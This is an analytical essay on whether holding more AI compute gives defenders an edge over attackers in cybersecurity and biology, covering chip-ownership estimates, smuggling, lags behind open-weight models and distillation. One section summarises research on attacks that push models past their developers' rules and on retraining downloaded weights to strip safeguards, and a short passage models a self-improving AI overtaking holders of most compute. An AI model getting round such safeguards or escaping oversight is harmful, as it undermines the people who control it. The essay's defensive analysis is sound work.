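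The attacker's advantage shrinks as the company removes flaws. With 20 flaws left, a full search takes the company about 21 times as much computing power as the attacker needs to find one. With a single flaw left, the attacker has to check half the software on average, so the company needs only twice as much. Attackers who choose one spot also have to find one worth choosing, so Withers' argument is strongest for systems with many flaws.

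Defenders can more than reverse the difference by sharing the cost, as Breunig suggests for open-source software. If 10,000 companies use the same 1,000 pieces of software, a single $1.5 million search covers them all for $150 per company, and each repair protects every company that installs it. This was part of the reasoning behind Glasswing. Many of the organisations that joined in June write software that others depend on, and Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

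But attackers will also spend more on searching such software for flaws, because one flaw works against all 10,000 companies. Each company also has a reason to wait for someone else to pay for the search. And a company's own code, settings and passwords aren't shared with anyone, so it has to check those at its own expense. The think tank's argument holds in those places. Extra layers of defence like those Lohn describes can help there, because they don't require the company to find every mistake.

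### Making AI models harder to misuse

AI models need defending too, because people try to get them to do things their developers forbid. Whether compute helps depends on how the developer uses it.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya, Barak and colleagues at OpenAI varied how much compute a model used to reason before answering and how much effort the attacker made. In most of their tests, attacks succeeded less often when the model used more compute, and the success rate often fell close to zero. The models had no special training against these attacks. More compute helped less when the rules left it unclear whether a request was allowed.

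This protection has the same cost problem as software defence. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack and the developer can't tell which. Doubling the model's thinking doubles the developer's inference bill for all 10,000, while the attacker pays only for its own request. A developer could reduce the bill by spending the extra compute only on requests that a cheap model flags as suspicious, but any attack the cheap model missed would then get no extra compute.

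Howe and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied training, the other main use of compute. They measured how often attacks made models of many sizes misclassify text, for example by labeling spam as a normal message. Without special training, larger models weren't consistently harder to fool. When trained on examples of attacks, larger models needed fewer examples but more compute to reach the same level of protection.

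Attackers gained steadily from extra compute even against models with this training, and for every model in the study they gained more from it than defenders did. The gap narrowed as models grew, however, and Howe and colleagues think defenders of large enough models might have the advantage in the long run. They are extrapolating from models much smaller than the leading ones, and from sorting text rather than refusing dangerous requests. Together, the studies give some reason to think that a developer's compute protects a model better when the model uses it to think about each request than when it goes into this training, although nobody has compared the two uses directly on the same models and attacks.

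Neither use offers much protection once an attacker has downloaded an open-weight model. The attacker can then control how long the model reasons and retrain it to remove the developer's safeguards.

### Biology

In biology, most of the defender's work happens outside computers. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Faster design would have saved a few days out of eleven months, most of which went on laboratory work, trials on tens of thousands of people, and preparing to manufacture. Health services then had to get the vaccine to everyone. Better AI could shorten some of this, for instance by choosing candidates that are less likely to fail in trials, but people in a trial would still take weeks to develop immunity and months to show whether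 it lasts.

Those months matter because a disease spreads while defenders work. If infections double every week, 100 cases become about two million in 100 days. Health agencies and vaccine developers aim to produce a vaccine against a new disease within 100 days, less than a third of the time it took in 2020.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that biology favours attackers because a pathogen spreads by itself, whereas defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for very large numbers of people. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where he thinks defence has a chance of keeping up if people invest in it. Until better defensive technology exists in biology, he would rely mainly on preventing attacks, including by stopping AI models from helping with them.

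Laboratory work slows attackers down as well. Someone with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and can fail at any stage. Partly for this reason, the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues treats the size of the real danger as uncertain. But it reports that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Such advice takes very little compute, and it is no less useful to an attacker if defenders have a thousand times as many chips, although defenders can use their chips to watch for such requests on closed-weight models.

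Zuckerberg accepts that biology needs more than a compute majority, and argues for controlling the materials. This has a clear advantage over controlling the models, because physical ingredients can't be copied for free the way a downloaded model can. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can check what a customer is ordering and who they are. Compute helps them check orders, since software has to compare each one with known dangerous sequences and, increasingly, recognise new sequences that would do the same thing. But a single supplier that doesn't check may be all an attacker needs. Finding such suppliers and making them comply is a job for governments.

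Defenders can also prepare before they know what the disease will be. Stockpiled masks and better air filters work against many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has seen yet, so defenders can use them without the long wait for a vaccine. AI might help design a cheaper filter, but factories have to make it, and the owners of millions of buildings have to install it.

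## Measuring who holds how much

Zuckerberg's rule requires defenders to have more computing power than attackers, and checking whether they do means first deciding what to count. Researchers now have fairly good estimates of who owns the world's AI chips and rougher estimates of who uses them, but they know very little about how much of that use is for attack or defence.

### Chips, operations, tokens and money

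Counting chips is the easiest method, but a new chip can do many times the work of an old one. *AI Chip Owners*, by the research group Epoch AI, therefore converts chips into "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (simple, low-precision calculations) by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

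H100-equivalents measure the operations an owner could run if every chip worked at full speed, but chips often wait for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a newer index that accounts for these waits. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while available operations grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips are evidently better at this work than their rated speed suggests, so H100-equivalents probably overstate what the owners of older chips can do.

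The owners and users of chips are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, and Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. If a criminal gang rents chips from Amazon, the data lists those chips as Amazon's, and anyone adding up the defenders' chips would include them.

Counting the operations each side uses for attack or defence would be better, but the same operation can serve either purpose. A request to find flaws in a web server looks the same whether the sender wants to repair the server or break into it. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) gives the example of pattern-recognition software, which can detect intruders or help them avoid detection.

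The developer of a closed-weight model can at least count the tokens that each account uses. Token counts are useful for comparing users of the same model, but much less so for users of different models. Given the same token limit, DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through AISI's simulated company network than an older Claude model did. Tokens also differ in how much computing they take, since text that a model processes again takes far less than new text.

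Spending is a convenient measure because companies often publish it, but budgets from different years aren't comparable. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Prices can also rise for a while, as they did in early 2026, when the hourly rent for an AI chip went up by about 30 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Spending also doesn't show how much computing power a thief gets by using somebody else's account, because the thief pays nothing.

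Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If defenders have 80 chips and attackers have 20, but the attackers' software gets four times as much out of each chip, the two sides have equal effective compute. In principle this is the best measure of what a side can do, but the multiplier differs from task to task. If Sanfilippo is right that there are flaws a weaker model can't find at all, no multiplier exists for those flaws.

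### Why holdings mislead

Even a perfect count of what each side owns can mislead about which side has more computing power in a particular attack. Suppose defenders own 99 of the world's 100 units of computing power and an attacker owns one. The defenders use 1 per cent of theirs for defence and divide it equally among 10,000 targets, such as companies and hospitals. The attacker uses a tenth of its unit against one target, which is about 1,000 times as much as that target has for its defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) discusses attackers' freedom to choose whom to strike and when.

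| | Defenders | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Units owned | 99 | 1 |
| Units used for defence or attack | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Units at the chosen target, if each target defends itself | 0.000099 | 0.1 |
| Units at the chosen target, if all run the same software and share fixes | 0.99 | 0.1 |

When defenders own 99 times as much computing power as the attacker but each target defends itself, the attacker still leads by about 1,000 to 1 at the target it chooses. With the same ownership, defenders lead by about 10 to 1 if all the targets run the same software and share their fixes, because the defenders' whole effort then protects each target.

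Using more of the defenders' compute for defence helps less than sharing. Even raising the proportion used for defence from 1 to 10 per cent, an enormous change, would leave the attacker ahead by about 100 to 1 at an isolated target. But the attacker gets this lead only by concentrating its compute. If it divided its tenth of a unit among all 10,000 targets, the defenders would lead by about 10 to 1 at every one, even with only 1 per cent of their compute used for defence.

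Most organisations use some shared software and some of their own. If defenders split their effort equally between shared software and each target's own code and settings, they lead by about 5 to 1 on the shared software but trail by about 2,000 to 1 on everything else, so a sensible attacker will look for a mistake in the settings.

An attacker with much more compute than a small clinic still might not break in, since a clinic with few programs might be able to fix all their flaws with very little compute. So Garfinkel and Dafoe's ratio-for-success, which compares the defender's investment with what an attacker needs, would be more informative than how much compute either side holds. But nobody can calculate it for a real clinic without knowing how many flaws its software still has.

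### Who owns and who uses the chips

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that between 12 and 16 million of these were running, since it takes months to install chips in a data centre. By its count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the total, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had about a quarter. If these companies count as defenders, then defenders already hold the majority of computing power that Zuckerberg describes, at least by ownership.

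Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, whether or not they owned it.

| Developer | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
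| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The best estimates add up to about 6.1 million chips, probably less than half of those then running. Smaller developers, open-weight models, image and video generators, and the systems that choose what people see online use much of the rest. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that Meta split its chips roughly evenly between advanced AI and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements to show.

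Estimates of each country's share depend on the method. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and production data, puts 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, based on known clusters of AI chips, was about three quarters for the United States and 15 per cent for China as of May 2025.

Both methods put the United States far ahead, but the second has large gaps in its data. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *GPU Clusters*, estimate that their data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the computing power in the world's clusters, though they think the distribution is broadly representative. The Federal Reserve (2026) also uses Epoch's cluster data, and treats the Chinese figures as a minimum because much of China's computing infrastructure is hidden.

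Governments own much less AI computing power than companies do. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20 per cent. The police and armed forces that Zuckerberg uses as his model of defence would therefore have to rely mostly on machines they don't own.

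All these figures go out of date quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the total at the end of 2025 was probably less than half of what exists now.

### Smuggled, rented and stolen compute

Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out chips that reach China despite American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

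Epoch's estimate of chip smuggling combines two methods. The first starts from court cases and news reports about chips that left legitimate suppliers, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two alleged schemes, involving servers from the manufacturer Supermicro and a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed, make up most of this total. Epoch lowers the total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators and journalists detect between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggled chips. This wide range causes much of the uncertainty, because a 10 per cent detection rate would mean eight times as much smuggling as an 80 per cent rate.

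In the second method, Epoch multiplies the likely number of sellers in China (estimated at 38 to 150 for 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year. This gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 530,000 from the first method.

Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), the think tank where Withers works, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, most likely about 140,000. Epoch's figure for that year is 169,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because the ChinaTalk estimate builds on the CNAS one and Epoch took its method of counting sellers from CNAS.

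Trade records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents, and servers also reach China by other routes.

Smuggled chips don't necessarily go to attackers. One reported order, worth $120 million, was for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. American rules also generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that nobody outside the cloud companies seems to know how much Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its compute unless cloud companies have to check who their customers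 are.

Estimates like these are possible for a country because a ring that moves tens of thousands of chips leaves behind invoices, shell companies and customs records. Criminals need far fewer chips, and ten old ones would have been enough for any of the campaigns Puri studied. The range for Google DeepMind alone is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents wide, so all the computing power that criminals use could be smaller than that range.

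Some criminals steal computing power by breaking into a company's cloud account and running AI models on it, which security firms call LLMjacking. The cloud provider still owns the chips and the victim gets the bill, so this computing power looks like the defenders' own. An account with $10,000 to spend would pay for about 60 attacks at $168 each, the typical cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on AISI's Zero Energy range. AI developers' threat reports mostly describe particular cases of misuse, and security firms may estimate what a theft cost the victim, but neither gives a total for stolen computing power.

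### The share that goes to defence

In the worked example, the defenders used 1 per cent of their compute for defence. Nobody knows the real figure. Epoch AI's breakdown of developers' compute has one category for research and training and another for inference (about half each at OpenAI in 2025), but none for defence. Banks, hospitals and governments don't publish their figures either.

Anthropic's accounts give a very rough idea of how much of its compute goes to defence. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The $100 million in credits that it promised to Project Glasswing is about 1 per cent of that. The true share could be lower, because the credits are valued at what customers would pay for them, which may be more than they cost Anthropic to provide. It could also be higher, because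 many other customers use its models for security without credits.

Measuring the defenders' share would also require deciding how much of a model's training to count. Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws for defenders, but Anthropic's customers can use the same kind of model to write software or summarise documents. Its training made the search for flaws possible, so some of it should count as defence, but counting all of it would be absurd. Tokens would be easier to count, because developers could publish how many their vetted security customers use each month. That figure would set a minimum for defenders' use.

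The attackers' share of computing power is also unclear. CNAS (2026) reported in February that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether a cyberattack depended on new AI capabilities or on conventional methods.

### Measuring results instead

Measuring whether attacks are getting harder and doing less damage may be more practical than measuring inputs. Irregular's cost per success does this for a single AI model in a test. In *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (2025), Healey and Jain of Columbia University try to do it for the whole internet. They define winning as a lasting shift in advantage from attackers to defenders.

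Healey and Jain sort the evidence into threat (what attackers have to do), vulnerability (how weak the software is) and consequence (how much harm results). For each category, they ask what people would see if defenders were gaining. If companies patch quickly, for instance, attackers can't keep using the same flaws year after year. They rely on figures that security companies and the FBI already publish. These sources have many faults, but Healey and Jain look for trends rather than exact values, and trust a trend more when several sources agree on it.

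| Category | Indicator | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Time before companies detect and remove intruders | From over 400 days in 2011 to about 12 |
| Vulnerability | Scanned applications with none of the ten best-known types of web flaw | From 32% in 2020 to 52% in 2025 |
| Vulnerability | Median time to fix a serious flaw | From 112 days in 2017 to 37 |
| Consequence | Incidents that companies report each quarter | About 6.5 times as many as in 2008 |
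| Consequence | Median loss per incident | About 15 times as high as in 2008 |

Defenders have improved in the first two categories, but the harm has still grown. Schneier (2025), in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, praised the work and summed up its surprising conclusion that defenders have a long way to go but are doing better than people think. Harm may have grown despite the improvements because better defences drive out the weakest criminals and leave the more dangerous ones. Another possible reason is that the gains are uneven. Since 2008, companies with revenues of over $1 billion have become about a third less likely to have an incident, while small businesses have become twice as likely to have one.

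Some indicators are hard to interpret. Google counted 97 zero-days in use in 2023, over 50 per cent more than the year before. That could mean attackers are finding more flaws, or that faster patching has stopped them from using old ones. Attackers now exploit a newly published flaw within about five days, down from 63 in 2018. Healey and Jain also count this as a good sign, because quick patching may be forcing attackers to hurry, but attackers may simply have become faster. The second explanation has become more likely now that AI can help turn a published patch into an attack.

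Results also don't show what caused them. Ransomware gangs took in 35 per cent less money in 2024, and the company that measured this credited police action, international cooperation and victims who refused to pay, none of which depends on who has more chips. To test Zuckerberg's claim, researchers would need to compare organisations that use different amounts of compute for defence and see which suffer less, but the data on defensive compute don't exist.

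A broader argument, based on results, is that the balance between attack and defence hardly changes when technology does. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, and hackers have neither taken over the internet nor disappeared from it. One explanation is that both sides get the new technology, and that attackers have to defend themselves too. The incident figures in Healey and Jain's article show a 6.5-fold increase, which is evidence against the strong version of this argument even if some of the increase reflects better reporting. The evidence does support the weaker claim that attacks have grown much less than computing power has.

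Even the weaker claim offers little reassurance about biology. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without any noticeable rise in biological attacks, but such attacks are so rare that their number would probably look steady until the first very bad one.

The pattern of cyberattacks may also be about to change. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) expects AI to bring back, at least for a while, the days when widespread flaws caused most incidents. In January 2003, a worm called SQL Slammer spread across the internet within minutes, and the investment bank where Healey worked disconnected for a week to install the patch. The time intruders spend undetected has improved most impressively, but it would be almost no use for measuring an attack like that.

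## How long a compute lead lasts

American technology companies own most of the world's AI chips and may well keep that lead for years. That lead could still stop protecting people, because training a model with a given ability takes less computing power every year. An attacker with few chips can eventually train a model that only the leaders can train today, or download one that somebody else has trained.

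### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) begins with the falling cost of training. Training a program to recognise pictures with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips did more work per dollar and better algorithms needed fewer operations.

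Their model has two steps. Spending i dollars buys b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h depends on the hardware. Training with b operations produces a model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a depends on the algorithms. Putting the steps together gives

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, so the same performance costs less each year and more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same money also buys better performance each year, which they call the performance effect. The developers with the most money benefit from this too, so they usually reach new abilities first.

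Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power and a follower has one, neither buys any more, and algorithms become three times as efficient every year. Their effective compute then grows as follows.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 1 | 100 to 1 |
| After 2 years | 900 | 9 | 100 to 1 |
| After 4.2 years | 10,000 | 100 | 100 to 1 |
| After 6 years | 72,900 | 729 | 100 to 1 |

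If the leader is a defender and the follower an attacker, Zuckerberg's rule holds in every row. But if 100 units are enough to train a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, the follower has such a model after 4.2 years. The leader's 10,000 units then help only if its better model can help stop the weapon, for example by speeding up a vaccine.

A lead is also worth less once performance reaches a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits. These were over 99 per cent accurate by the early 2000s, so later improvements hardly mattered and followers could catch up. A ceiling might help defenders in software security, since whoever first has a model that finds every flaw in a program can fix them all, but it might help attackers in biology, who need only a model that is good enough. Pilz and colleagues think leaders near a ceiling could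 still defend themselves by running many more copies of the model.

### Years, if everyone trains their own model

If the leader has R times as much computing power as the follower, and efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, the follower matches the leader's present ability after

t = log R / log g

years. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute needs 4.2 years if efficiency triples every year, and two years if it rises tenfold. Cheaper chips shorten the wait for a follower whose budget stays the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in hardware at about 1.3 times a year, which would cut the 4.2 years to 3.4.

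The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, who now thinks progress is faster. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Ho's best guess is ten times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between two and 50. He calls the evidence shoddy. Developers often don't publish how much compute they used, and models soon do so well on any given test that it can't be used to measure progress over many years. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, estimates a rate just above the top of his range.

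| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Wait with a tenth of the leader's compute | Wait with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Ho's range | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 2024 study | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess | 1 year | 2 years |
| 50 times | High end of Ho's range | 7 months | 14 months |

Very small actors may have to wait longer, because some improvements help more with more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. Ho reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Most of the efficiency gains that researchers have measured since 2017 may come from two changes whose benefits grow with compute in this way. If so, the leaders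 achieved much of that gain by building larger models, and someone with a few chips can't get the same benefit from the same algorithms. However, the experiments were tiny by current standards, and the paper extrapolates from them by about five powers of ten.

Leaders also keep buying chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so the ratio in the first table would normally grow too. This does not delay the follower, who is trying to reach the ability the leader has today.

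### Months, if somebody publishes the weights

Open-weight models are much closer to the leaders than these waits suggest. In July 2026, AISI estimated that they trailed the best closed-weight models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It matched each open model to the earlier closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and got about as far in simulated company networks as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them.

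Other measurements give similar lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in hacking as of October 2026, and four months in general ability since January. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, in which case the private figure is the better guide to what an attacker could do with an open model.

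A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall in the joint British and American assessment, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. AISI had warned in July that its estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open models would also make the big jump the leading models had made that spring.

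AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on 8 December that Moonshot's next model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so an attacker who wanted to run a comparable model privately had to wait about five months. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed broadly the same.

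Moonshot might have closed the gap further if it had wanted to. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on one hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still well above Kimi K3's 33 per cent.

### Why the gap is so short

Open-weight developers have far more than a hundredth of the leaders' compute. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (maker of the GLM models) combined. Under his best guess for efficiency, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should be a year behind. A lag of four to seven months would imply between a quarter and a half of the leader's compute. Some other factor therefore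 seems to be giving followers the equivalent of roughly three to five times the compute they have.

Distillation could account for much of that. A developer has a stronger model answer many questions, then trains its own model on the answers. Ho describes an early example in which a small language model kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. He reports that four billion tokens were enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. He guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute several times over but doesn't close it.

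Distillation works less well when the student model is much smaller. On a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. A developer can also prevent distillation by keeping its model private, but then most defenders can't use the model either.

Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* credits Moonshot's good work on data, algorithms and training tasks, and doubts that distillation from American models contributed more than a little. Developers can also rebuild an idea without using the original model. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But leaders can borrow ideas from followers as well, and Ho doubts that this kind of copying could make up for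 a tenfold difference in compute.

Zuckerberg defends distillation in Meta's essay, on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe. He wants American open models to lead and thinks restrictions on learning from other models would hold them back. This is in tension with his hope that defenders will sometimes have better models than attackers, because distillation lets attackers catch up sooner.

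Attackers who steal a leading model don't have to wait for a similar open release. On his blog, antirez, Sanfilippo argues that leaks are more dangerous than open releases. A model is only a few terabytes of data, so one person with access and bad intentions could copy it, even if its developer never intends to publish it. Open-weight models usually come out after testing, when similar closed models have been on sale for some time, whereas a thief could have a leading model before most defenders do.

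The table of waiting times doesn't apply if the attacker steals or downloads the weights, because in it Pilz and colleagues assume that people can use only the models they train themselves. An attacker who has the weights needs only enough chips to run the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a model with around three trillion weights, which would fill the memory of about 19 H100s if stored at half a byte each. Few people have those at home, but a criminal group could rent them. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the performance of leading models within a year.

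An attacker with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need two to four years to train a model like Mythos 5, but had to wait about five months for someone else to train one. The length of the next wait depends partly on business decisions. Meta plans to start releasing open models again, and a leading company that published its best model would lose its lead the same day.

### When a hundredth of the chips is enough

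A small actor might also overtake everyone else. Zuckerberg concedes in Meta's essay that self-improving AI might let this happen. He writes that such a system could, in theory, learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of electricity.

If an AI has a share s of the world's compute and uses it m times as efficiently as everyone else, it pulls ahead when s × m is larger than 1 − s, that is, when s is larger than 1/(m + 1). For m = 100, as in the sudden leap that Buterin described, the threshold is just under 1 per cent, so holding 90 or even 98 per cent of the chips would not be enough to stay ahead.

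Zuckerberg's remedy is for several companies to build so much capacity that they can keep up in self-improvement while still devoting the significant majority of their compute to what people ask for. Suppose they give 10 per cent of their chips to self-improving AI, which becomes 100 times as efficient, and 90 per cent to people. If only the first group of chips runs the improved software, the self-improving AI has about 92 per cent of the effective compute. If the companies copy the software onto the other chips, people are back to 90 per cent. The remedy depends on copying improvements quickly and on whether the companies can trust software that an AI wrote to make itself more capable. Zuckerberg says little about either in his essay, though he does want companies to monitor what such systems aim for and to coordinate if they see harmful behaviour.

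Ho's best guess is that training becomes a hundred times more efficient every two years for everyone, so a hundredfold gain is not remarkable in itself. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of running finished models improves more slowly, by about three times a year, excluding gains from cheaper hardware. The exception matters only if one system makes the hundredfold gain much faster than others can copy it.

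Some research suggests that a system with few chips would struggle to make large algorithmic advances. A review by a University of Chicago team, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the largest past advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and test. If future advances are similar, the actors with the most chips will usually make them first. According to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, even millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results.

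But this is evidence about how people have made progress so far. Ho points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. He also expects leading companies to gain more and more from using their own AI for research. The exception would then be most likely to arise inside a company that already has many chips, where a majority of computing power held by "defenders" would help least.

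### What a short lead is good for

If attackers will have today's leading abilities in about five months, defenders can use that time to prepare. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It begins when a leading model first has a dangerous ability and ends when the ability is widely available. Toner argues that the cost of reproducing any ability falls so fast that preventing its spread would require increasingly intrusive controls. She would rather assume that it will spread by a roughly predictable date and prepare society before then. Pilz and colleagues had earlier called the same interval the critical period, and wanted developers to tell governments what they find so that nobody wastes it.

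The buffer is useful only for defences that can be completed before it ends. Five months is enough to find and repair flaws in a well-run company's software, but it would not have been enough to develop a Covid-19 vaccine, which took eleven months, and it won't be enough for a small manufacturer to replace its old accounting system. Slower defenders don't benefit even if the leaders stay five months ahead indefinitely, because each new ability brings a new buffer of the same length, and an organisation that needs six months to respond is a month late every time.

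The time can be much shorter for a particular flaw, because attackers can study the repair to find it. Epoch AI reported in October that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by looking for dangers before they release a model. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, and it relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so organisations have to replace the affected methods rather than fix the code.

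The two companies told the US government first, and they are keeping their methods secret. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The newer "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods several years from now, but will instead finish in the first half of 2027.

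This is close to the best case for the performance effect. Developers with some of the largest compute supplies found the danger first and reported it, and a replacement already existed. But two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, which suggests a third could soon do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI warn that American labs are not the only ones doing research. They also won't publish exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how much of the buffer has passed.

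If open-weight models took four to seven months from the announcement to reach the same ability, they would do so between April and July 2027. It could take longer, because the models that found the weaknesses aren't public and AISI measured the lag in hacking, not mathematics. If the April to July estimate is right, Anthropic and OpenAI would finish replacing their cryptography at about the right time, but a hospital or bank that needs several years would finish too late.

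Even a fast replacement protects only what people send afterwards. If any of the weaknesses let attackers read encrypted messages, someone who recorded those messages years ago can wait for a model that can break the encryption.

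## Ways to give defenders more compute

A few months' lead protects only organisations that can get a leading model, afford to run it, and act on what it finds. A small town's water utility may not be able to do any of these. Developers and governments have begun to offer defenders access to models, money and chips, but less often the staff to use them.

### Grades of access

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed that developers share models with strong hacking abilities in a way that favours defenders. It called this differential access and described three grades:

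- Promote access: if a model adds little to what attackers can already do, the developer opens it to everyone and may pay defenders to adopt it.
- Manage access: if a model is riskier, the developer checks who its customers are, controls which abilities each can use, and favours defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers.
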